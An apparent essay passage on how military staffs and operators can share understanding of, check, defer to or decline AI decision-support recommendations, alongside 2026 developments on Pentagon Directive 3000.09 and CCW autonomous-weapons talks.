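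It also ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. By early December the Pentagon did not seem to have publicly announced a new version, so the January 2023 text is the latest available. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover the software that links sensors to weapons. The current directive doesn't apply to a program that routes supply convoys, and it may not apply to planning software that isn't part of a weapon system.

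According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 revision added the Pentagon's ethical principles to the directive, so new weapons programs have to follow them. But CSET's *A Common Language for Responsible AI* found that the five principles are not enough by themselves to guide everything from development to operations. In October 2026, NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* reported that a congressional watchdog had found that Pentagon AI projects don't always closely follow the department's own guidelines.

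Congress may turn some of this into law. The Senate's version of the annual defense bill would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the bill, which had not reached the Senate floor at the time, doesn't describe what that judgment would look like.

International rules are further off. Before the CCW's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* (Travers, 2026) described the draft as a possible basis for a future agreement. At the conference's midpoint, Stop Killer Robots reported that 98 states supported a legally binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the CCW decides by consensus, and its 128 parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate one (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks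 on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*).

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, writes that Russia refused the word "negotiate". The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its legal status. The group of experts will keep drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the result should be binding, according to *No Agreement to Open Talks on Binding Rules for Autonomous Weapons* (Nihon Jiji Shimbun, 2026). So for now, "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is not binding on any state. Even a binding version would apply to weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, not to systems that only give advice.

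### Dividing the understanding

Phrases such as "relevant individuals" suggest that several people can share the understanding. John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that much scientific knowledge already works like this. One of his examples is a physics paper whose 99 authors measured the lifetime of certain short-lived particles. No one author could have done the whole experiment, and some could not have explained how others got their part of the result. Hardwig reasoned that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group as a whole knows it. He also concluded that rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself.

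A military staff can divide its work in a similar way. Testers learn where the system fails, and analysts learn where tonight's evidence came from. The commander knows what the convoy is for and which losses she is willing to risk. None of them could learn all of this in the time available.

The difficulty is in combining what different people know. Suppose a tester knows that cranes on a bridge make the radar image worthless, and an engineer knows that a crane is standing on this one. Unless they talk, nobody will know that the chance of a fallen bridge is 25%, not 60%. Before the Minab strike, an analyst had reportedly noticed changes at the site, but the analyst's note never reached commanders. If a warning has to pass through four people, and each passes it on nine times out of ten, it reaches the commander only about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

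A commander's staff may have only minutes to decide, whereas Hardwig's physicists had months to compare their results and other laboratories could look for errors for years afterward. So each member of the staff needs to know enough about the others' work to recognize which information they would want. The tester should send out the rule about cranes in words that an engineer will recognize, and the engineer should know that the system reads radar images. The commander need not know why cranes spoil an image, as long as someone who knows why is watching for cranes.

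Some parts of understanding a recommendation are harder to delegate than others. A commander can take a likelihood ratio from a tester, because the tester can measure it and she can't. If she also takes the judgment of proportionality from someone else, she needs to be able to say what would change it, since she is the person most likely to hear that the helicopter flight is off. A staff that divides its understanding well also has to assign someone to combine the parts before the order goes out, because nobody will check whether the system has done this if everyone assumes it does.

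### What an operator can still do

Sometimes Moss has to decide about a recommendation before he or anyone he can reach understands it. He can defer openly by following the advice and writing in the log that he relied on the system without checking the driver's report. The log entry does not improve tonight's decision, but it keeps others from counting his approval as a second opinion and lets headquarters find out later how often unexamined advice was wrong. It does not shift responsibility to the machine. Ramos had trusted his men's reports, and he immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. Open deference is suitable when someone has tested the system on similar cases and a mistake would waste hours but not lead to deaths.

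He can also consult another source, and the best one may be a person who understands what he doesn't. If Ferrer is in the next room, he can hand her the decision. If he consults another machine instead, it shouldn't rely on the same radar image and driver's report.

He can also narrow the action so that less depends on what he doesn't understand. If the two roads share their first twenty kilometers, he can start the convoy at once and choose at the fork. Or he can split the convoy. At a 60% chance that the bridge is down, sending four of the forty trucks by the short road raises the average delay per truck from 10 hours to 10.5, but gives a 40% chance that the first supplies arrive ten hours sooner. If the town is short of medicine, that may be worth the extra half hour. A commander who is unsure of a target can order a drone to follow the truck instead of destroying it, since following the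 wrong truck does far less harm than striking it.

Delay is useful if something will change in the meantime. Waiting an hour for a drone can save a convoy time, as calculated earlier, but waiting for a driver who is off the air until morning only adds hours. Delay can also make a decision easier to justify without improving anyone's understanding. If the market beside the truck closes at six and the launcher is likely to stay put, a strike at seven might endanger almost nobody. The commander would then depend much less on the system's assessment of how many deaths are acceptable.

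Finally, an operator can decline to use the recommendation. This is seldom a good idea for the convoy, because the forty trucks still need a route. Moss may not understand the case for the detour, but that isn't evidence for the short road. If he throws out the 60% because he can't explain it, he has only the general knowledge that nine in ten bridges are standing, and he will send the trucks to the river on less information than the system had.

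A strike is different, because the law often favors holding fire when there is doubt. Under Additional Protocol I, attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and must treat a person as a civilian if they are unsure. Declining can still be disastrous if the launcher is real and shoots down a helicopter. But a commander who can't tell why the system picked this truck, has no test results for trucks like it and can't find a less harmful option should not order the strike. She should also report what she couldn't establish, so that the next officer who gets the same recommendation knows what to look for.
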